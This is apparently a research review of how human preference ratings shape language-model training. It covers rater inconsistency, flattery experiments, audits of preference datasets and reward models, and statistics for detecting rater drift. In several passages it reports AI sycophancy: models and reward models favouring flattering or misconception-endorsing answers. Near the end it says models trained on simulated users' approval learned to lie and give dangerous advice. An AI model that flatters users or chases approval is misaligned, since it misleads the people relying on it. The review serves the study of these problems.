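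PRISM shows that a company could change which model raters prefer by recruiting in a different region. The sample still leans white, Western and educated, so the differences across the world's users are probably larger. PRISM collected its ratings within a single month, so it can't show whether people's tastes change over time. It is one of the few datasets that link ratings to detailed profiles of the raters, so *PRISM-X* (2026) uses it for experiments on personalised training.

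### The same person, the same answer, a different score

When people disagree, they may have different values, or the same person might have given a different score an hour later. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on six decades of survey research to examine whether human feedback records real preferences. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave nearly unrelated answers. Later researchers concluded that some respondents have no opinion and answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

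Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a range from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. A non-attitude is a score with no opinion behind it. Raters form a constructed preference on the spot from whatever stands out at that moment, so it carries some information but may not last. A measurement artifact comes from a misread task or a careless click. A genuine preference should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

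They propose four checks: repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of two answers, and compare a rater's verdicts on different items that involve the same value. For a rater $a$ who has scored a set $X$ of items twice, the first check gives

$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\left[\,|r_1(x) - r_2(x)| \le 15\,\right]$$

which is the share of repeated items whose two scores, on a 100-point scale, lie within 15 points of each other. None of the checks would catch one rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean supportive. Both are perfectly consistent, but they are answering different questions.

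To see the range in real data, the team searched PRISM for people who had scored exactly the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points, and classed 25 of them as non-attitudes. For example, one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The team classed another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem balanced or evasive. Four were artifacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that just repeated the user's words. The remaining one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

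These proportions describe only the inconsistent ratings, and they depend partly on the researchers' judgment. The researchers classed a case as a non-attitude largely when they could not imagine anyone having a stable view of the content, so it's unsurprising that they put all 18 cases involving greetings and small talk in that category. The same "You're welcome" might also deserve different scores after a useful conversation and a useless one.

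It is harder to say how common such contradictions are. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 136 of 683 near-identical pairs in PRISM, about 20%, had scores at least 15 points apart. They also report that the median rater contradicted themselves on 56% of similar pairs, which is in line with a count in their appendix that uses the same similarity cutoff but covers 43,933 pairs. That larger pool may include different models' replies to the same prompt, which raters are supposed to score differently, so 20% is the safer estimate.

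In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts tested the effect of wording by making the same request in different words. Between the two versions, 71% of ratings stayed within 15 points and 17% moved by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

| Reworded request | Ratings that moved over 30 points | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording |
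|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find flaws | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

The last two rows have different consequences for training. Individuals changed their scores about as often in both, but for the app the changes cancelled out and the average barely moved. For the reactor, enough people moved in the same direction to lower the average by 15 points. Collecting more ratings would average out the individual swings but not the shared one. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably find "ignoring alarms" more reckless than the technical phrasing of the other version. Even so, a company that rewrites its prompts between rounds could produce a similar shift without noticing.

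Long periods of stressful or distressing work might also change what raters prefer. If colleagues in the same conditions changed in the same way, pooling their votes would not cancel the effect. So far this is a hypothesis with a proposed audit but no measurements of raters to support it. A direct test would have raters judge the same neutral pairs before and after a shift of distressing material and compare them with colleagues who spent the shift on ordinary material.

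### What a consistency filter removes

If some ratings carry no information, a company might drop the raters who produce them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. Both figures need careful interpretation, because the filter for "inconsistent" raters doesn't measure what that word suggests.

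The team sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of the rater's scores, drawn at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall. Raters with ratios below the median, the more consistent half, gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. The pool's average harm score lies midway between the averages of the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

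The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and set the label by majority vote on whether the harm score exceeded 50. Panels of consistent raters gave a different label from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. The headline figure of 18.6% matches the sum of these counts if the set contains about 150 prompts, in which case using only consistent raters changed about 11% of the labels.

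Whether those flips are corrections depends on why the dropped raters gave lower harm scores. Carelessness could be the cause, because random clicks average about 50 and would lower the scores of prompts that most people consider very harmful. But no rater in this analysis scored the same prompt twice, and a careful rater can have a high ratio. Suppose two people score five prompts about self-injury, two of which come from users who want to avoid the risks. One person gives all five about 90. The other gives 20 to the two cautious prompts and 90 to the rest. If both also give low scores to harmless topics, the second person has the higher ratio and is more likely to be dropped, despite paying closer attention to what each user wanted. In a separate analysis of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues expected a careful rater to score a self-injury question lower when it came with a safety purpose.

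The filter doesn't seem to exclude an identifiable social group. Among 97 raters, age, education, income, politics and religion explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. But a permissive attitude to risk is a view about how cautious a model should be. A company that applied the filter would get a stricter reward signal and could describe the change as data cleaning. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. A better test would be to show the permissive raters the same prompts again. If they repeated their low scores, the filter would be removing an opinion.

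The team suggests that 5–8% of each rater's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 extra ratings add only $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats within days would also show how much a rater's scores vary when nothing has changed. A company needs to know this before it interprets a change in scores on an anchor set months later as drift.

### Scores, choices and unread text

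With a thumbs-up, a person rates one answer, while in a side-by-side test they choose the better of two. These two methods may disagree. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people sometimes choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for the same effect in feedback on language models. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for single answers by Alpaca 7B, a small open model, and separately collected choices between pairs of the same answers. They turned the scores into choices by assuming the higher-scoring answer would win. The two methods disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons by people and on 59.4% of about 42,000 comparisons by GPT‑3.5. In some cases, raters seemed to give higher scores to very detailed answers but to choose the more accurate answer when they saw two together.

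The 58% includes both reversed preferences and pairs that tied on one method but had a winner on the other. Raters could call a pair equal when choosing between answers, and ties in the scores were probably common, since people gave a large share of the answers the maximum of 7. Ordinary disagreement between people also contributes, and a fourth rater matched the majority of three others on only 62.7% of the pairwise choices.

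The feedback method nevertheless affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT‑3.5's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of several answers. When people judged the results by choosing between answers, the system built on choices beat the original model by 11.2 points and the system built on scores beat it by 5.3. When people gave scores, the choice-based system's advantage was 4 points and the score-based system's was 5. So a company that replaces side-by-side comparisons with thumbs-up/down ratings can change which answers its reward signal favours, and may then confirm the change by evaluating the new model with the same kind of rating.

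Raters also don't read everything they judge. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared 1,000 pairs of answers, with three people judging each pair. The software blurred the text except where the rater held the mouse, so it could record which words they read and for how long. Raters returned to text they had already read in 54% of the trials. They went back to the answer they chose more often (38%) than to the one they rejected (25%), and those who re-read usually finished on the answer they chose, as if checking it.

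Raters disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers. Many answers put a caveat or correction at the end, where it may have little influence on the rating. de Langis and colleagues also found that raters who re-read an answer agreed with one another more, while long reading times and frequent moving back and forth went with less agreement. A slow rater may therefore be facing a close call, and an employer who judges quality by speed would be misreading the data. Raters had to uncover blurred text to read it, which takes effort, so they may skip less when reading normally.

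### Users who ask about their own lives

Users usually rate answers to their own questions, often about situations they have a stake in. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on how flattery works in that setting, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and GPT‑4o had disagreed. Each participant read either a reply that endorsed the poster's behaviour or one that agreed with the forum users.

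In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, under the same title, gives the chatbot's hidden instructions. One version treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as the opposite. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the answers of people who used the flattering version differed from those of people who used the critical one.

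| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends | Quality of the reply | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. A warm, chatty tone did not significantly change whether people felt in the right, so a company couldn't remove the effect by making its chatbot sound more formal. When people were told that a machine had written the reply, they trusted it less than a reply they believed a person had written, but flattery changed their judgment just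 as much.

Few participants seem to have rewarded flattery knowingly. They called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" about as often as they did the critical one, and the effects of flattery were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. A user who presses thumbs-up after such a conversation may sincerely think the advice was good.

The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral condition. They compare a chatbot that always takes the user's side with one that always condemns the user, so part of the gap could come from people disliking the critical chatbot. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition is hard to build because participants often read neutral replies as implicit agreement. The participants were also all American, and norms about apology and blame differ elsewhere.

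Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy grows worse when people rate answers to their own prompts. In these experiments, participants who imagined somebody else's dispute preferred the flattering reply at least as much as those who discussed their own. This is some evidence against the conjecture, but the experimenters had told the first group to put themselves in the poster's place. A proper test would add raters who judge the same replies as outsiders, as a contractor would.

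### Why a company gains even when nobody pays for flattery

Participants in the live chat received $4 for about 20 minutes whichever chatbot they used, so they had no financial reason to prefer agreement. No employer had told them what to reward either. They still rated the flattering chatbot higher and said they were more likely to use it again.

A rough calculation shows how much a preference of this size could affect training. The confidence interval for the live chat implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen person who used the flattering chatbot would rate it higher than a randomly chosen person who used the critical one would rate theirs about 59% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this to a reward gap of about 0.37. If a starting model agrees with users 30% of the time,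 ideal training at strength 4 would raise agreement to about 65%. The calculation assumes that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings follow the same pattern as these survey answers, which nobody has checked. It also compares ratings by different people instead of choices by one person.

A company that ignores users' ratings in training can still select for flattery if it uses an A/B test to decide which version to launch. The experiments suggest that more people would return to a slightly more agreeable version, so users' preference could lead the company to launch it even if nobody there wants a flattering product. Correcting this would lose the company some of the returning users it is trying to keep, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to do so.

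This is evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show that any company acted on it. Minutes after one conversation, participants said they intended to return, and nobody tested whether they would. Other incentives push the opposite way. A business that pays for accurate legal or medical summaries loses money on a model that agrees with its mistakes, and AI companies want to avoid public embarrassment.

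The effect over months of use could be larger or smaller. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who was not part of the study, says she has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. But the preprint by Cheng and colleagues raises the possibility that users would like flattery less once they recognized it, just as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. Participants learned which chatbot they had used only after rating it, so the experiments can't show whether users who knew a chatbot was flattering them would still rate it highly.

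## Audits of preference data and reward models: measuring what they favour and how it changes

In preference data collected for training, two answers to a prompt usually differ in length, layout, tone and content all at once, whereas an experimenter can write two replies that differ mainly in whether they flatter the user. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, describe this lack of control as a basic obstacle to working out why people chose as they did. An audit searches thousands of choices for traits that the winning answers share. Auditors can study the preference data or the reward model, and the results can differ because a reward model may miss some of what raters favour and may favour traits that raters do not.

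### Starting from a list of traits

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether raters' choices teach models to agree with users. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's open dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 then labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 traits, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each trait became a number $\phi_i$, equal to +1 if answer A showed more of it, −1 if B did and 0 if neither did. The team fitted a weight $\alpha_i$ to each trait so that the formula

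$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

predicted the raters' choices as well as possible. A weight of 0.24, for example, turns an even contest into a 56–44 one. No trait had a much larger effect than that. Together the 23 traits predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that the team had set aside for testing, while a reward model with 52 billion parameters managed about 72% on the same kind of data.

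Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive traits, though not always the top one. Raters also chose truthful answers more often. The regression suggests that agreement gave an answer an advantage when the other labelled traits were equal. It can't distinguish agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong, and it can't detect traits that weren't labelled.

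### Finding traits without a list

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) derives the traits it studies from the preference data itself. An existing language tool converts each answer in a pair into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, only about four of which are active for each pair. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis", and a second model checks the description against 300 other pairs. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when the difference in length is held constant.

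The features achieved about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset where some raters explained their choices, at least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four random inactive ones. The method is weaker on factual accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numbers that represent an answer's meaning probably don't record whether the answer is true.

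They applied the method to seven datasets. The table gives some results from five of them, in percentage points of predicted win rate.

| Dataset | Who judged | Won more often | Won less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting (−14); going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Crowdworkers discussing values | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on controversial topics (−14) |
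| LMArena | Visitors to a public website that compares models | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries discussing values | Optimistic framing without criticism (+12) | Emphasising environmental sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit | Forum users, through upvotes | Informal language or slang (+7) | |

HH-RLHF's raters tend to favour refusals, while LMArena's visitors tend to vote against them. If a company moved from contractors' ratings towards public votes, its reward signal could therefore become more tolerant of harmful requests even if no individual changed their mind. To test how much a few comparisons matter, Movva and colleagues reversed the winner in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%,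 where guessing would score 25%, and its other scores barely changed. Such an edit is a reasonable decision for a developer to make, but it overrules the raters and so changes whose values the data represents.

The result for sustainability probably reflects the prompts rather than the raters' politics. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues suspect that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. A reward model could still learn to mark down environmental concerns in answers about energy policy, where they matter.

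Averages also hide disagreement among raters. On average, raters in Community Alignment strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, so the measured preference depends partly on whom a company hires.

The candidate answers limit what any audit can find, because raters cannot reveal which values they prefer if the answers in every pair express the same values. Both PRISM and Community Alignment asked raters to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, which often differed in style and in whether they engaged with the question, whereas Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately diverse values.

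A simpler approach is to ask a language model for the rules. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the method in which an AI judge compares answers by written principles. They start with the choices and look for principles that would reproduce them, in five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair and the rater's choice, then proposes rules that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
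2. A program groups similar rules.
3. It keeps one rule from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to the comparisons, and the program counts how often the rule picks the rater's choice.
5. The program drops rules that do more harm than good or rarely apply, and returns the best few.

The test is whether a model that follows these rules can reproduce choices it hasn't seen. To make the test harder, Findeis and colleagues reversed every verdict in the AlpacaEval dataset, so that the correct rules contradicted the model's default preferences. With rules drawn from just 65 comparisons, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed verdicts, compared with 27% without the rules. The method can therefore detect preferences that the language model doesn't share, which matters if raters' preferences drift away from those of current models.

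Findeis and colleagues note that their rules only correlate with the choices, and that different sets of rules may fit equally well. They also applied the method to the regional differences in PRISM. The group that favoured Mistral 7B seemed to want concise answers, while the group that disliked Llama 7B often seemed to want more detail. These explanations come from 30 and 80 comparisons respectively, and the researchers had too little data to test them on new comparisons, so they are best treated as guesses.

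Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, using the top ten preferences that each found in each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted raters' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 rules from Inverse Constitutional AI, which also missed the preference against refusals on LMArena. The rules tend to be broader, and some predicted choices that the features did not, so an auditor could reasonably use both methods.

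### What the reward model learns and what it adds

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) studied two small open reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier model was trained only on comparisons from language tasks such as summarising, while the later one was also trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers had both models score all 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF and checked which answer in each pair scored higher.

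The earlier model agreed with the human choice in 57% of pairs and the later one in 74%. In the other 26%, the later model scored the rejected answer higher. That 26% is made up of 18% where both models disagreed with the human choice and 8% where only the later model did. Training on HH-RLHF also corrected the model's verdict on a different 26% of pairs. The paper's abstract ties the 26% disagreement rate to pairs on which a language model disagreed with the raters, but the calculation covers the whole dataset.

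This figure is a poor measure of how far the reward model departs from human values. The much larger reward model that Sharma and colleagues cite as a benchmark also failed to predict about 28% of raters' choices. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the HH-RLHF pairs, and its labels showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of them. In the rest, its labels matched the raters' choices in 86% of the pairs that both reward models had got right, but in only 34% of those that both had got wrong. The raters may have made mistakes in those pairs, or the three models may share a bias. Revel and colleagues think that ambiguous pairs are a large part of the cause.

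Their comparison of the two models is more useful for studying drift, because the answers and labels stayed fixed while the reward model changed. A regression estimated how much each of 19 traits added to an answer's score. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points before training on HH-RLHF and raised it by 2.09 afterwards, while the gain from eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The two models' scores covered similar ranges, about 14 and 15 points, so a difference in scale can't explain the whole change. The later reward model was still sensitive to surface wording. Its agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71% when another model rewrote a sample of the answers in a different tone, and the drop was clearest where the rewriting made a rejected answer sound more positive or a preferred one less positive.

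Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 on prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. It scored an answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison favours the sycophantic answer, because that answer was persuasive and detailed, and the researchers had chosen it from 4,096 drafts as the one another reward model scored highest. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. People who didn't hold the misconception and couldn't look anything up also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Having someone other than the user rate answers is therefore not enough to prevent a reward for agreement if the rater can't tell who is right.

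Auditors can score every possible one-token answer to a question when a reward model is open. (A token is a word or fragment that a model handles as one unit.) In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply. The vocabularies contain between about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. Two models by the same developer ranked the tokens very differently. One put "love" at the top and violent crimes and slurs at the bottom, while the other put "freedom" at the top and mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom.

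The researchers compared the models with people using rankings from a website whose visitors choose between pairs of things, people and ideas taken from Wikipedia. Any two reward models ordered a pair of these items the same way about 77% of the time on average, while a reward model and the human ranking agreed about 65% of the time. (These percentages convert the rank correlations in the paper, 0.55 and 0.29, and ignore ties.) In one troubling gap, "Black people" ranked around 200th among visitors to the site and around 6,600th on average among the models, out of roughly 7,500 items. Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness is responsible, because names of minority groups often appear in the unsafe answers that raters reject.

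They also found that the models tended to score common words higher, and that reward models built on the same pretrained language model shared some of its quirks. A reward model's preferences may therefore also drift when a company switches to a new pretrained model, even if it refits the reward model to exactly the same comparisons. One-word replies are far from normal use, though, and Movva and colleagues question whether the results extend to realistic prompts.

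### The traits that recur, and a dispute about agreement

Length and layout come up in almost every audit. Findeis and colleagues found that a rule favouring the "overly lengthy" answer matched 57% of choices on LMArena and 58% in PRISM, but only 52% in AlpacaEval. A rule favouring numbered lists matched 62% to 73% of choices across the three datasets, though it applied to far fewer pairs. Both preferences make sense for a rater who is short of time, because lists are easy to skim and a long answer looks thorough even if the rater stops halfway.

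Preferences for neutrality and criticism differ between datasets. Raters in PRISM tended to favour answers that stressed neutrality, while visitors to LMArena tended to reject them. Reddit users favour criticism, but raters in Community Alignment disfavour it. A company can't apply a single correction for human bias on such traits, because the direction of the bias depends on the people and the setting.

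The evidence on agreement with the user is the most disputed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta argue in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) that earlier studies counted too much agreement as sycophancy. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test cases. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

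| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| LMArena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

They conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate, which casts doubt on the theory that raters generally teach models to flatter. The results for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fit this conclusion. LMArena is an exception, because its raters favoured agreement more when the user's moral claim was invalid than when a factual claim was valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any category with more than 100 pairs, so a single figure could be off by about a dozen points, but the contrast between LMArena and Community Alignment is about twice that.

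The overall differences also look small partly because the two answers were equally agreeable in 40% to 70% of pairs. When they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and LMArena. That is about the rate estimated earlier from Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment. At that rate, strong training could more than double agreement. The comparison is rough because the 59% includes both valid and invalid claims.

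Sharma and colleagues and the Meta team both find that answers in HH-RLHF that agree with the user are preferred more often than they are rejected, but they differ over how much of that agreement is a fault. The Meta figures don't control for other traits, so some of the advantage could come from those answers being longer or more direct.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward sycophancy most, and comparing the datasets could help test this. Visitors to LMArena rate their own conversations, and they show the strongest preference in the table for agreement with invalid moral claims. But raters in Community Alignment also started their own conversations, and they showed almost no preference for agreement. The datasets also differ in their raters, topics and answers, so neither result settles the question.

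### Measuring change over time

Most of these audits describe a dataset or a reward model at one moment. If a company ran the same audit on its January and July comparisons and found that agreeable answers won more often in July, it couldn't conclude that its raters had changed. The prompts could have changed, the model could have started writing better agreeable answers, or the company could have rewritten its instructions to raters. An anchor set, a fixed set of prompts and answers that raters judge each time, rules out the first two explanations.

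The following figures are invented for illustration. A company keeps 400 anchor pairs, each with an agreeable answer and one that corrects the user. Raters choose the agreeable answer in 200 pairs (50%) in January and in 232 pairs (58%) in July. If the two rounds were separate samples, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{400} + \frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{400}} \approx 0.035$$

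or about 3.5 percentage points. The rise of 8 points is about 2.3 times that ($z \approx 2.3$), and chance alone would produce a difference this large in either direction about 2% of the time.

The rounds aren't separate samples, though, because the same pairs appear in both. A paired analysis looks only at pairs whose verdict changed. If $b$ pairs switched to the agreeable answer and $c$ switched away from it, then

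$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

The difference $b-c$ is always 32 here, but it is stronger evidence of drift when fewer pairs switch in total. If 50 pairs switched towards agreement and 18 switched away, $z$ is 3.9. If 116 switched towards it and 84 away, $z$ is back to 2.3. About 200 switches would be expected if the January and July verdicts on a pair were independent, so pairing helps only if raters are fairly consistent. Repeating items, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would show in advance whether they are.

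The evidence could be weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, verdicts by the same person tend to be similar. Suppose a different group of ten people judged the pairs in each round, 40 pairs per person, and the correlation between verdicts by the same person was 0.05. The variance would roughly triple and the unpaired $z$ would fall to 1.3, so the company couldn't tell whether tastes had changed generally or it had happened to hire people with different tastes. Second, a company that tracks 20 traits should expect one to pass the usual threshold of 1.96 by chance. A standard correction raises the threshold to about 3.0, and the $z$ in the example exceeds that only if raters are consistent.

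Smaller shifts are harder to detect but can still matter. With unpaired samples, a company would need nearly 10,000 verdicts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 52%. Under ideal training at strength 4, that two-point shift would raise agreement from 30% to 37%, and the eight-point shift in the example would raise it to 61%.

Even a clear change on the anchor set doesn't show whether the people or their orders changed. If the company hired new raters and rewrote its instructions between January and July, either could explain the rise. The solution is a crossed design, in which old and new raters each judge the anchor pairs under both old and new instructions. The company should assign instructions at random within each group, because people who have read the new instructions can't forget them. Here are invented July results for the same example, with 400 verdicts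 in each cell:

| Share choosing the agreeable answer | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original raters | 51% | 57% |
| New raters | 52% | 58% |

The original raters chose the agreeable answer 50% of the time in January, so their own taste moved by about one point. Hiring new people added another point, and the new instructions added six. The standard error of the instruction effect is about 2.5 points, so that effect is reasonably clear, while the other two are indistinguishable from zero. At 50 cents a rating, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, the audit would cost $800. Without it, the company might blame its raters for a shift caused mostly by its own instructions.

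Examination boards that rely on human markers have long had a similar problem. When they reuse an essay question, they can mix scripts from an earlier year into the new pile and check whether today's markers give them the same marks. If the marks differ, a chief examiner can defend one as correct and retrain the markers to give it. A company has no such standard for a pair of answers about assisted dying, so if raters' views have changed there, restoring the old verdicts would be a choice about values rather than the correction of an error.

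The pairs in an anchor set must differ on the traits the company wants to track. They should include users who are right as well as users who are wrong, or a rise in justified agreement will look like sycophancy. If a language model labels the traits, the company has to keep using the same version, since Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed with the labelling model. Raters who are used to better answers may also judge old ones more harshly, so the set needs new pairs now and then, and raters should judge both old and new pairs for a while. An anchor set shows only how raters have changed, so a company that wants to know about the model also has to track the model's positions through training.

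The company can use the same pairs for its reward models if it compares the difference in reward within each pair, because raw scores vary widely between models. Across the ten models Christian and colleagues studied, the average score for the same set of tokens ranged from −30.4 to +16.6.

### What outsiders cannot audit

Nearly all of this evidence comes from public datasets and small open reward models. Meta's researchers studied three public datasets, not the ratings behind Meta's own assistant. Christian and colleagues noted in 2025 that Meta, Mistral and Google had openly released language models but not their reward models.

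Without a company's preference data, outsiders can't tell which answers raters compared, who the raters were or what instructions they had. They also can't run a crossed design, which requires the old instructions and access to the old raters. A public dataset isn't a reliable substitute, because preferences often reverse from one dataset to another. Even a perfect audit of HH-RLHF, which dates from 2022, would reveal little about what a company's contractors favour in 2026.

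Sharma and colleagues could examine the reward model behind Claude 2 because they worked at or with Anthropic. Their results describe a single model from 2023.

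## Training experiments: what changes when the feedback changes

An audit can show which answers raters favour, but not how training on those preferences would change a model. To test that, researchers train copies of one model on different feedback and compare the results. They mostly use small open models, because outsiders can't retrain a company's flagship model. Some experiments track a model's positions on public issues, while others reward the model for pleasing simulated users and track how it treats them. Ordinary preference data changed the positions rather little, but training on simulated users' approval led models to lie and give dangerous advice within a few rounds.

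### Measuring a change of position

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) saved copies of its models at intervals during training and put the same questions to every copy. The researchers took the questions from PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values, and rephrased participants' statements as questions. They grouped the questions into 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, and kept 50 per topic, for a total of 550. Each question had to call for a judgment, such as whether a country should stop immigration, rather than a fact, such as the current immigration rate.

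Every copy wrote five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers compared GPT-4o's verdicts with their own on 100 answers and found them consistent. They define a model's value on a topic as three averages, one for each stance $s$:

$$v_\theta(T)_s = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\right]$$

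Here $\theta$ is the model, $T$ the topic, $x$ a question on that topic and $y$ one of the model's answers. The three averages add up to one. Drift magnitude is the change in one of them between two points in training, $t$ and $t'$:

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

Drift time measures how early the change happens. If $n_{\text{ext}}$ is the number of training steps before the average comes within the 95% confidence interval of its eventual peak or low point, and $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of steps in the whole phase, then

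$$\eta_s(t,t') = \frac{n_{\text{ext}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

A drift time of 0.1 means that the model reached its highest point in the first tenth of the phase. Drift time is informative only when the drift's magnitude is large, because even a nearly flat line has a highest point. Both measures also don't capture the reasons for a stance, so a model that opposes immigration to protect wages gets the same score as one that opposes it on cultural grounds.

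### Example answers set the positions

Bhatia and colleagues began with four open models trained only to predict text: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They used supervised learning to fine-tune each model on two sets of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions for everyday tasks with model-written answers.

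Fine-tuning on WildChat made models more neutral, while fine-tuning on Alpaca made them more supportive of whatever the question was about. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral share by 38 percentage points, with a drift time of 0.09. Alpaca raised the same model's neutral share by one point and its support by 15 points. The other models and topics showed the same pattern.

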